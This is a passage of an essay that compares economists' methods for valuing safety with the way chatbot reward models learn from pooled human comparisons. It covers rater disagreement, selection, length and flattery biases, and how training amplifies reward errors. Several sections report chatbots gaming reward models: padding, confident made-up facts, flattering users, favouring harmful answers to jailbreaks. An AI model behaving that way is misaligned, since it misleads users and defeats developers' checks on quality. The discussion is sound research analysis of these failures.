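of comparisons. The pooled logit turns this into a reward gap of log(0.572 ÷ 0.428), or 0.29 in A's favour, and a chatbot trained on it will write in legal English.

The result would be the same if the second group preferred B by 100, because they already pick B almost every time. Collecting more verdicts wouldn't help, because a population in which everybody preferred A by 0.29 would also choose it 57% of the time, and in that population A really would be better on average.

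Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much each person counts in a pooled fit. When the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's utility weights, and a person's influence is the average of

P × (1 − P)

over their comparisons, where P is the chance that they pick the first answer. This is 0.25 for a rater who is torn, 0.045 for one with a gap of 3, and 0.00005 for one with a gap of 10. So the people who care most about a difference have the least influence on it.

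Their remedy is to fit the reward model to maximize the number of verdicts it predicts correctly, instead of using the usual penalty based on probabilities. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's differences are symmetric around the average, as they are in economists' standard mixed logit with normal distributions. In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method would still choose letter A over letter B, because the two groups are not symmetric and it follows the majority on each pair.

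### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that with more than two answers, when every pair is equally likely to come up, the reward model's pooled ranking follows the Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century.

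*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of wins | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

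The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Although its lead is tiny, a system that searches for the top score will still select it.

The Borda count also depends on which answers developers show raters. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points to a related weakness, well known to voting theorists, in which adding near-copies of one option can change the winner. A developer could do this by accident when sampling many similar drafts from one model.

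To see how often it matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group liked each answer. For 306 questions, some change in how often the answers were compared would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would change the top answer. These calculations from survey responses show that ordinary disagreements are large enough to cause this problem, but they don't measure how often it affects deployed chatbots.

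Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

They propose learning a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can spot hidden disagreement where the range is wide. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This rule is sensible when the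 low scores come from people checking for harm, but if raters simply have different tastes, it would let whoever dislikes an answer most decide.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion: the best achievable average utility divided by the average a method achieves, in the worst case. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and let β be how sharply choices respond to them. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

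(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 when β is 5.

The proof uses an extreme version of the two letters. Suppose 1% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 99% get nothing from it and about 0.004 from each of the rest. With β at 5, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the data can't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is 2.53 times that of any other answer.

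RLHF can do worse than this limit. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that when the chatbot is free to move far from its original behaviour, the distortion of the Borda rule is at most twice the limit, or 5.07 here, a tighter bound than before. In practice, the chatbot has to stay close to the original model, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. One reward function cannot fit every pair of answers, and its fit may be worst for the rarely compared pairs that the chatbot has to choose between.

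An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit in every setting studied. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, so it doesn't need to give each answer a single score.

Worst cases may be rare. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews studies of typical electorates, where Borda does well. For example, if voters' utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, Borda comes to maximise average utility as the electorate grows. The worst-case bounds are therefore a poor guide to how much utility pooling usually loses. They matter most for questions like the one about the plain-language letter, where a minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

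### Telling raters apart

Reward learning can also use the economists' remedy of following the same person across several choices, provided developers keep an anonymous identifier for each rater. If every rater judged the two letters twice, with a fresh verdict each time, 54% would pick A both times, compared with 33% in the population where everyone prefers A by 0.29. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of verdicts like these to estimate how much raters disagree, and then correct the pooled fit for that disagreement.

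Repetition is much worse at measuring strong preferences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how repeated verdicts reveal the size of one user's preferences, and notes that such verdicts may be hard to get. A rater who prefers B by 6 units picks A about once in 400 comparisons, and one who prefers B by 10 units picks A about once in 22,000. Nobody will judge the same letters 22,000 times, and most people would repeat their first answer each time. Developers could instead write intermediate drafts about 2 units apart and add up the measured differences, since raters' choices vary at gaps of that size.

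Shirali and colleagues also consider panels with a member of every type. When a panel is unanimous, the odds that it chose A over B are the exponential of its members' summed gaps, so unanimous verdicts reveal average utility. If each panel has three raters who prefer A by 3 and two who prefer B by 10, the sum is 9 − 20 = −11, and unanimous panels choose B about 60,000 times as often as A. But only about one panel in 9,400 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such panels must throw away the split verdicts to reach the right answer. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more training and storage.

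Before modeling disagreement, developers need to separate it from carelessness. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) covers methods that learn rewards and raters' reliability together. One earlier model of this kind assumes that an unreliable rater follows the same reward function with its sign reversed. That works for someone who has misread the instructions, but a rater who consistently prefers plain English would look the same on these letters, and the method would treat her preference as unreliability. Checking raters on questions with a known answer, such as whether a letter has the right date, is a safer test of care.

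Developers can also tailor answers to different users, an option that regulators mostly lack. A regulator has to set one air quality standard for a town because everyone there breathes the same air, but a chatbot can write letters in plain language for some users and in legal language for others. For matters of style, this is better than any average of users' preferences. It is less useful where an answer affects other people, or where developers want one standard of truth for everyone.

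### Who becomes a rater or a user

Even a perfect model of the raters describes only the people who took part. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users save a few seconds of reading, but a poorer student may miss the chance to go to college as a result.

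Developers can easily correct some of this by reweighting. If people who need plain English make up 30% of the public but 10% of raters, giving each of their verdicts 3.9 times the weight of anyone else's brings their share up to 30%. But this assumes that the raters who need plain English resemble the people who need it and didn't sign up, and somebody who finds official letters very hard to read is unlikely to take a job comparing them. Reweighting also doesn't remove the pooled logit's bias against strong preferences.

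Raters also sort between tasks. If a company lets them choose, those who agree to grade violent content will tend to be the people it disturbs least, so a reward model fitted to their ratings will understate how much such content disturbs others.

Rawat observes that economists expect this kind of problem because the people in their data choose their own situations, while reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally generated their own data in simulators. Companies can regain some of the control that simulators give by inviting a random sample of the public and assigning tasks at random. They would still have to record who refuses, since the sample loses its value if people who hate the task drop out.

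Users can also leave. Suppose a chatbot has 500 users who like long answers and 500 who like short ones, and it starts giving long answers. If 300 of the second group leave, 71% of the remaining users favour long answers, and developers who train on their feedback will make the answers even longer. The usage records will look better every month, but a survey of people who have left would reveal the problem.

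Public leaderboards have similar weaknesses. Chatbot Arena ranks models by pooling visitors' comparisons in one Bradley–Terry fit, so the ranking depends on who visits and what they ask. Gölz and colleagues add that the ranking also depends on which models the site pairs together, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### What the average leaves open

Even if developers solved all of these problems and knew how much every member of the public preferred each answer, they would still have to decide how to combine the preferences. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give a definite ranking from comparisons. A rule that helps whoever is worst off doesn't, because adding 5 to all of one person's scores can change who looks worst off without changing any of that person's choices between answers.

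That is a limit on the data, and it does not make the average fair. In the summaries example, the long summary gives 4 points to a third of readers and nothing to the rest, while the medium summary gives everyone 1 point. Someone who cared about equal treatment might well choose the medium summary, which the Borda count also happens to pick. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and mention that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

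Strong preferences should not always win either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The 40% who prefer letter B by 10 units might need plain English to understand their tenancy, or they might badly want the letter to threaten the landlord. Their verdicts would be the same in both cases, so developers have to consider what people want as well as how much they want it.

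## Hidden causes of choice and how to find them

The logit rule treats everything the analyst has not recorded as a random draw, unrelated to the pay and risk in the data. But hidden causes are often related to both. Dangerous jobs also tend to be noisy, cold or done at night. If workers get extra pay for the noise and cold, an economist who records only the danger will attribute that pay to the danger. Similarly, if raters like thorough letters and thorough letters happen to be long, a reward model can learn to score letters higher for being long.

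### Three ways to misread a pay gap

Suppose workers want v dollars a year for each 1 in 100,000 of risk, and c dollars a year for each weekly hour of night work. If each unit of risk comes with d more hours of night work, a regression of pay on risk alone finds a slope of

v + c × d.

With v at $80, c at $20 and d at 2, the slope is $120, so the economist reports a VSL of $12 million when the true one is $8 million. This problem of omitted attributes also arises outside wage studies. In the Sierra Leone example, leaving out travel time nearly doubled the estimated VSL.

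Economists can add the missing attributes as controls, but the controls may also remove some of the effect they want to measure. In a 1995 study, J. Paul Leigh found that pay no longer rose significantly with risk after he controlled for each worker's industry (described in Hintermann, Alberini and Markandya, *Estimating the Value of Safety with Labor Market Data*). Perhaps pay had seemed to rise with risk because some dangerous industries pay well for other reasons. But industry and danger are so closely related that the controls may also have removed the differences in risk that Leigh needed to estimate its effect on pay.

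Measurement error in the recorded risk pulls the slope towards zero, as careless answers about beliefs do. If the error is random, the slope becomes

v × variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of error).

The third fault is unobserved productivity, which hides hazard pay when more productive workers hold the safer jobs. If the workers found at each extra unit of risk have skills worth m dollars a year less, and the data don't record those skills, the slope is

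v − m.

With m at $100, the estimated VSL is minus $2 million. Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and Unobserved Productivity*, modelled workers' choices of pay and job conditions and found that this bias can be "surprisingly large".

But m could also be negative. Some people, such as a roofer with excellent balance, are good at staying safe and may earn more by taking dangerous work that others would do badly. Kniesner, Viscusi and colleagues (2005), in *How Unobservable Productivity Biases the Value of a Statistical Life*, used five rounds of American data on the same workers and found that ignoring hidden differences between them made the VSL too high, which fits the idea of safety skills. So economists can't assume that unobserved productivity always leads them to underestimate hazard pay.

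### Four measures of the same risk

In *On the Measurement of Job Risk in Hedonic Wage Models*, Black and Kniesner (2003) checked how well American data measured the risk of dying at work. They matched a 1995 survey of workers to four official measures, which came from two agencies and grouped deaths by industry or by occupation. Perfect measures would have a correlation of 1 with each other, but the correlations between pairs of these measures ranged from 0.30 to 0.53.

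Some errors come from grouping jobs with different risks. Industry death rates don't separate miners from mining clerks, and one of the agencies put police officers and dental assistants in the same occupational group. A worker's reported occupation can also be wrong, since workers and their employers agree on it only 58% to 81% of the time.

If two measures of risk have random errors of equal size, their correlation equals the fraction of the true VSL that remains after measurement error shrinks the estimate. With a correlation of 0.53, a true VSL of $8 million would appear as about $4.2 million. Adding controls makes this worse because they account for some of the true differences in risk but not the errors. With Black and Kniesner's full set of controls, the correlations ranged from 0.41 down to 0.02. At 0.02, a true VSL of $8 million would appear as $160,000.

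A second measure offers a way to correct the first. When their errors are unrelated, the only thing the two measures share is the true risk, so

v = covariance of pay and measure 2 ÷ covariance of measures 1 and 2.

In one of Black and Kniesner's examples, the correction made the estimated price of risk 40 times as large, which is too big an increase to trust. They show that the method fails because the errors are not random. Random errors would give every pair of measures the same covariance, but the covariances differ widely.

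Black and Kniesner suggest that some errors depend on who the worker is. A convenience store may give its night shifts, when robberies are most common, to older men. The official rate for shop clerks then understates the older men's risk and overstates that of younger women. The wage regression controls for age and sex, so errors that vary with them can bias the estimated VSL in either direction. Many of Black and Kniesner's own estimates were negative, which random error alone would not explain if workers were paid for danger.

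### Following workers from job to job

Panel data, which follow the same people over time, can remove the effect of skill. If a worker's skill is worth the same in two jobs, it cancels when an economist subtracts one wage from the other:

change in pay = v × change in risk + effect of other changes in the job.

*The Value of a Statistical Life* (2012) applies several versions of this method to American workers, using better risk data, and estimates that value at $6 million to $10 million. Controlling for hidden differences between workers mattered more than which technique was used to do it.

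The last term in the equation is still a problem. Lee and Taylor (2017) point out in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* that workers in panel studies usually change their recorded risk by moving to another industry or occupation, which changes much else about their work. Subtracting wages removes the effect of the worker's skill but not the effect of any night work that comes with the new job.

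Hintermann and colleagues used British data on 2,458 men in full-time work, followed for up to three years, from 2001 to 2003. Simple regressions gave suspiciously large VSLs that changed greatly with the choice of controls. Once the researchers allowed for hidden differences between workers and for the possibility that pay and risk had common causes, they found no evidence of extra pay for risk.

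This is good evidence that the simple regressions were unreliable, but weaker evidence that British workers got no hazard pay. The average risk was only 1.24 deaths per 100,000 a year, less than a third of the average in a comparable American study. At $80 per unit of risk, the average worker's hazard pay would be about $100 a year, which is hard to detect when wages also change for many other reasons. Hintermann and colleagues also suspect that some workers who appeared to change industry had only been reclassified. In a 2006 version of the study, blue-collar workers' VSL was within the usual range but not statistically significant, as one would expect if the data were too weak to show whether workers got hazard pay.

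### Looking for changes in risk from outside

Economists get better evidence when something outside the worker's control changes the risk. They call such an event an instrument if it affects pay only through risk. The VSL is then

change in pay caused by the event ÷ change in risk caused by the event.

Lee and Taylor used surprise safety inspections of American factories between 1987 and 1997. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration focused on 20 dangerous industries and chose at random among plants in the same state with similar sizes and recent inspection histories. A first inspection roughly halved a plant's death rate, and the improvement lasted for the rest of the study. Lee and Taylor compared inspected and uninspected plants in the same industry, so high pay in certain industries could not be mistaken for hazard pay.

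Taylor (2019), in *Identifying the Value of a Statistical Life*, reports that each fall of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly death rate lowered production workers' hourly pay and benefits by about $0.34. Over 2,000 working hours, that comes to roughly $680 a year, so

VSL ≈ $680 ÷ 0.0001 = $6.8 million

in 1990s prices. Taylor's figure in 2016 dollars is $9.39 million, with a 95% interval from $3.09 million to $15.69 million. Pay without benefits gives only $5.7 million to $7.0 million, so benefits are themselves an attribute that most wage studies omit.

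An inspection might also lower pay by forcing the plant to spend money on repairs. But the pay of clerks and managers at the same plants did not change, which makes this explanation less likely. Taylor also cites earlier research in which inspections cut non-fatal injuries by 15% to 22%. Some of the fall in pay may therefore reflect the lower risk of these injuries rather than the lower risk of death, in which case the VSL is somewhat too high.

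Speed limits provide another outside change. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and 40 states did so at once. An ordinary regression shows no link between speed and deaths, because drivers slow down when ice or roadworks make a road dangerous. The new limit changed speeds for a reason unrelated to these dangers. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that it raised speeds by about 4% and death rates by roughly 35%.

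In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, they calculated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for every extra death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour,

125,000 × $12.33 ≈ $1.54 million.

A state that accepted this exchange valued the time at least as much as the life, so its VSL was at most $1.54 million. The argument assumes that legislators knew the likely number of deaths and chose as a typical driver would have. This upper bound also depends on the value of time, and would be half as large if drivers would pay only half their hourly wage to save an hour.

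Federal rules made air bags appear abruptly in a given car model from one model year to the next. In *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015) compared used-car prices for the model years before and after this change. They estimated a median VSL of $9 million to $11 million, though imprecisely. A sizeable share of buyers seemed to put a negative value on air bags, probably because they distrusted them.

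| Evidence | Who made the choice | Estimated VSL |
|---|---|---|
| American panel data | Workers changing jobs | $6 million to $10 million |
| British panel data | Workers changing jobs | No extra pay detected |
| Speed limits | State governments | At most $1.5 million (1997 dollars) |
| Safety inspections | Factory workers | $8.5 million to $10.6 million (2019 dollars) |
| Air-bag rules | Used-car buyers | $10.6 million to $13.0 million (2019 dollars) |
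| Army reenlistment | Soldiers | $500,000 to $900,000 (2019 dollars) |

Greenberg and colleagues, who studied the soldiers, supply the 2019-dollar figures for inspections and air bags.

### Why credible designs still disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies probably reflects real differences in how much the people studied value safety. Adding detailed controls hardly changed Greenberg and colleagues' estimates for soldiers, so omitted attributes probably don't explain most of the gap between soldiers and factory workers. Young men who volunteered for the Army may ask for less money to face danger.

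The studies also measure different things. The speed-limit figure is an upper limit on what a state would pay, and a driver may feel more in control than a factory worker does. An instrument also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. A buyer who thinks an air bag will injure her has no reason to pay for one, however much she values her life. Random inspections likewise reveal v only if workers know how much safer the plant has become, so the highly visible inspections Lee and Taylor used are better evidence than secret ones would be.

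Chance explains more of the spread than the single figures show. The inspection study's interval includes most of the panel and air-bag estimates. Drafts of that study also reached different conclusions. Lee and Taylor (2019) say earlier research may substantially overstate what workers would pay for safety, but in their 2017 paper they endorse $9 million, close to the figures agencies already used.

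The estimates from soldiers, drivers and factory workers measure different things, so averaging them all would not give a better VSL for the whole population. For a rule on factory safety, the inspection study deserves the most weight. The best choice is far less clear for a rule on air pollution, which protects many people who don't work.

### Selective reporting

Economists can run a wage regression in many ways. Taylor describes an exercise with 129,600 versions, which differ in their risk data, controls and form of equation. If authors and journals favour positive, statistically significant results, the average published estimate will be too high even when each calculation is correct.

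Imprecise studies are the most affected. Suppose the true VSL is $8 million and a study's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is also $8 million. An estimate is usually statistically significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so this study is published only if it happens to find a VSL of about $16 million or more.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, demonstrated the effect with their own speed-limit data by treating each of 21 states as a separate study. The average value of time saved per death was $1.14 million, but only three states had significant results, and those averaged $2.31 million. Publishing only the significant results would have doubled the estimate, even though chance could explain the differences between the states.

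Viscusi corrects for this by fitting a line through published estimates:

VSL = α₀ + α₁ × standard error.

Without selective reporting, imprecise studies should err in both directions and α₁ should be about zero. A positive α₁ means the line slopes upwards, and α₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Viscusi applied this to 1,025 estimates from 68 wage studies, and separately to the authors' preferred estimate from each study.

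| | All estimates | Authors' preferred estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected average | $12.0 million | $12.2 million |
| Corrected using the standard error only | $0.14 million | $0.08 million |
| Corrected with other study features included | $8.1 million | $3.5 million |

There is good reason to include other features, such as workers' incomes and the quality of the risk data. Most studies calculate the VSL by multiplying a percentage of pay by the average wage, so a sample of well-paid workers will have a higher VSL and a larger standard error. With only the simple line, this would look like selective reporting.

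Viscusi concludes that government agencies have good grounds for using published estimates, and that the lower figures come mainly from authors' choice of a headline number. There is clear evidence of that choice, since more than 5% of the full set of estimates are negative but none of the preferred ones are. But the corrected average ranges from almost nothing to $8.1 million, depending on which estimates and study features an analyst includes. The evidence for some upward bias is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular correction. Selective reporting also affects surveys, and Masterman and Viscusi attribute about 90% of the average published survey estimate to it.

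### Why reward models like long answers

A reward model has to predict raters' verdicts from text alone. Thoroughness is hard to recognise in a text, but length is easy. Suppose raters value each unit of thoroughness at v points, and each extra 100 words usually brings d more units. A model that cannot recognise thoroughness will give each 100 words a reward of

v × d.

If v is 1 and d is 0.5, adding 600 words of padding to the letter about the broken boiler raises its score by 3 points. The logit rule then predicts that 95% of raters will prefer the padded letter, though nobody wanted the padding.

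In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns like this in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. These figures don't show whether people liked the lists and jargon or whether better answers happened to contain them.

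To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting applied to both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

Four reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges in about 40% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, people if anything slightly disliked responses with more of a feature (the correlation with winning was −0.12), while a strong reward model had learned to favour them (+0.36).

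List formatting was an exception, because the models and the judges both strongly favored it and disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. Raters seem to want lists, at least for the short questions in this test. A developer who removed every feature that goes with a high score would remove some things people value, much as Leigh's industry controls may have removed real differences in risk.

### Edited pairs as natural experiments

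An edited pair does the same work as a random inspection. Lee and Taylor needed an event that changed a plant's safety and left the rest of the job alone. A developer can create such an event by editing a letter. If r is the reward model's score,

r(padded letter) − r(original letter) = effect of padding,

because everything else about the two letters cancels. This is one of the economists' best corrections for reward learning to adopt. As with changes to users' options, developers don't have to wait for an outside event, and they can produce thousands of edited pairs in a day.

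The edit has to change only the feature being tested. Replacing "damp" with a technical term may make a letter more precise as well as harder to read, just as an inspection that prevents deaths may also prevent injuries. The difference in scores shows only how the edit affects the reward model. To learn what people prefer, developers also have to show both versions to raters, preferably without telling them which feature is being tested.

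The older tools work less well for reward learning. Comparing two answers to the same prompt already works like panel data, because it cancels anything the answers share, such as the difficulty of the question. But it keeps every difference between them, including length, just as subtracting a worker's two wages keeps the effect of night work. Developers could also copy Black and Kniesner's use of a second measure by comparing two reward models. But models trained on the same verdicts will tend to make the same errors, and the correction would treat a shared bias toward jargon as true quality.

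Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edited pairs to retrain reward models, adding examples with the version that had the exaggerated feature labelled as worse. The average rate of disagreement with human judges fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change on a general test of reward models. The method relies on the developers' judgement that the feature is bad, and that judgement would be wrong for lists if people really do prefer them.

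Other corrections are applied after a reward model is trained. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures features such as the number of characters and paragraphs and adjusts the model as it scores an answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds and removes a direction in the model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing.

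*One Bias After Another* tests for flattery by adding a user's wrong guess to a question and counting how often a reward model that had preferred the right answer switches to the user's. Removing the direction cut this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on a set of school maths problems. A correction that works on one model therefore needs to be retested on others.

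Researchers can plant a false cue in the data to create a test in which the hidden cause is known. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added flattering phrases to some comparisons in a dataset, so that flattery became a strong but unreliable sign of a good answer. On unaltered answers, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model was generally the least accurate of those tested, especially when many training examples contained the phrases.

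Edited and planted examples can be artificial, so *BiasReducer* (2026) uses real ones. Its test set has 1,000 pairs from a public chatbot comparison site in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, yet the person chose the shorter one. A reward model that only favours length will fail on these pairs. But selecting pairs by which answer the person chose also includes cases where they clicked the wrong button, so even an ideal reward model would not score 100%. And because the set leaves out every case where the longer answer won, it can't show how much length matters to people on average.

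### When training searches for the errors

A regulator only applies a biased VSL, but training searches for the answers that a biased reward model overrates.

A small error in the reward model can grow quickly when a chatbot is tuned. Tuning weights each answer's original probability by exp(r ÷ λ), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller λ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the original chatbot's letters uses a confident tone to cover a made-up fact, and the reward model overrates those letters by 3 points but otherwise scores all letters equally. In a test on the original chatbot's letters, the average error is only 0.003 points. With λ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a bad letter by e⁶, or about 400, which makes 29% of letters bad. With λ at 0.25, 99% are bad.

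Selective reporting is a mild version of the same process. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's estimate doubled when they kept only the three states with significant results, out of 21. A chatbot in training chooses among vastly more than 21 possible answers.

Correcting one bias may only shift optimisation towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. They trained the model four times at each level, with different random starting points.

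The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the answers also became more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the penalty was zero, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that with length penalised, training increased confidence instead, which the reward model also rewards. Short answers also leave less room for caveats and reasoning, so brevity may explain part of the result.

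They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. Whether a correction succeeds depends on answers the chatbot starts to write only after training, which may be rare or missing in the test. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias.

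They propose examining what a chatbot writes after it has trained on the corrected reward. They recommend starting from at least two different chatbots and tracking length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. An alternative that needs less computation is to have each chatbot write many answers and examine the one with the highest reward. They prove that checks on the new answers can distinguish outcomes that a fixed test confuses, provided the checks cover the features the bias might move to.

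This requirement has no close counterpart in a wage study, because publishing a VSL doesn't lead workers to invent new kinds of job that exploit its errors. Developers would need to repeat their edited comparisons on each new version of the chatbot, with fresh human verdicts. They would also need people to read some of the highest-scoring answers without a checklist, since training may next exploit a feature that nobody has thought to measure.

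## Answers without consequences: surveys and paid raters

A traveller in Freetown who took the water taxi instead of the ferry gave up $38 and made the crossing herself. When a rater chooses between two letters to a landlord, she gives up nothing, and someone else has to send the letter. Her answer is a stated preference because it concerns a choice she doesn't face. Most of the human comparisons used to train language models are probably stated preferences too, although companies don't publish enough about their data to check the proportion.

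The rater is even further from a real choice than most people who answer economists' surveys, because she usually judges on behalf of a tenant she has never met. The OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, by contrast, covers only estimates of how adults value risks to themselves.

Some preference data come from people doing their own work. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an add-on for code editors that offered programmers two completions from different models and recorded which one they accepted. They then had to work with the code. A ranking of the models based on more than 11,000 of these choices differed from those in existing evaluations. The researchers attribute the difference to more realistic tasks, so it doesn't show how much having a stake in the result matters.

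| Source of the verdict | Whose task is it? | What does a bad choice cost the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater comparing two drafts | Someone else's | Nothing, unless it affects her pay |
| Visitor to a public comparison site | Often a test question | Usually little |
| User clicking thumbs-up | Her own | Something, but often after she has clicked |
| Programmer accepting a completion | Her own | Time spent fixing the code |

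Only the last row comes close to revealed preference. A thumbs-up comes from a real user, but she gives up nothing by clicking it, and she usually clicks before she knows whether the landlord will repair the boiler. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and explained that it had added a reward based on these clicks. So preference data from paid raters resemble survey answers, and so does much of the feedback from real users.

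### How economists ask about safety

Michael Jones-Lee, a British economist, proposed in 1969 that researchers should ask people how they trade money against risk. Loomes and Sugden (2022), in *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*, write that this was unusual at a time when most economists distrusted questionnaires. His first survey had one respondent. In his second, published in 1976, 31 people, nearly all academics or research workers, said what they would pay to fly with a safer airline.

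Jones-Lee argued that market data have no automatic advantage over survey answers, because they too come from an uncontrolled experiment. An economist studying wages has to guess what workers believe about the danger, while one running a survey can tell respondents the risk. This would remove the problem of mistaken beliefs if respondents understood and accepted the figures.

In the early 1980s, the UK's Department of Transport paid for the first large survey of this kind, with a nationally representative sample. Interviewers asked people to imagine buying a car in which the driver's yearly risk of death was 10 in 100,000. They showed the risk by blacking out some of the 100,000 squares on a piece of graph paper, then asked how much people would pay for a feature that halved the risk. Someone who would pay £60 has a VSL of £1.2 million.

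Economists call this method contingent valuation. The other common method is the choice experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in price, risk and other features. Economists then fit a logit model to the answers. The OECD counts 99 survey studies published since 2009, split about equally between the two methods.

*Monetary values of increasing life expectancy* (Hammitt and Tunçel, 2022) is an example of current practice. Hammitt and Tunçel surveyed about 1,000 Americans online about risk reductions that would add 7 to 28 days to their life expectancy. People said they would pay more for larger gains, and on average they valued a year of life at about $500,000. But Hammitt and Tunçel acknowledge that people have little reason to think hard, or even to answer honestly, when nothing important depends on the answer.

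### Spending imaginary money

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. In the choice model, the VSL is the weight on risk divided by the weight on money, a ÷ b. If people give imaginary dollars only half the weight of real ones, the survey finds

a ÷ (b ÷ 2) = 2 × (a ÷ b),

which is twice the true VSL, even if they judge the risk perfectly.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers 28 studies that used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. Stated payments averaged 2.6 times actual ones, but a few extreme results pulled up the average, and the median ratio was 1.35. The bias also grew with the stated amount. Their model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, and overstatement by a factor of two when they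 say $32.50.

Other reviews disagree about the size of the bias. Kanya et al. (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2 across 50 papers, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average overstatement at 21%. Ordinary goods are easier to test than safety, because researchers can seldom sell someone a measured reduction in their risk of death. With results this varied, dividing every survey VSL by one standard number would be a poor correction.

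If a rater overvalued both drafts of a letter by the same amount, the error would cancel in the comparison. The trouble comes from costs that fall only on the user. Suppose letter A tells the tenant to keep a diary of the damp and get three quotes from plumbers. This thoroughness is worth 3 points to the tenant, but the work costs 4, so A is worth 1 point less than a simpler letter B. A rater who gives the work only a quarter of its true weight puts A ahead by

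3 − (4 ÷ 4) = 2 points.

The logit rule predicts that raters will pick A 88% of the time and that tenants would pick it 27% of the time. Raters who are paid to read may overvalue long answers for the same reason.

### Paying almost the same for ten times the safety

A scope test checks whether people offer more for a larger benefit. Suppose they would pay $50 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000 and $60 to reduce it by 10 in 100,000. The two answers imply

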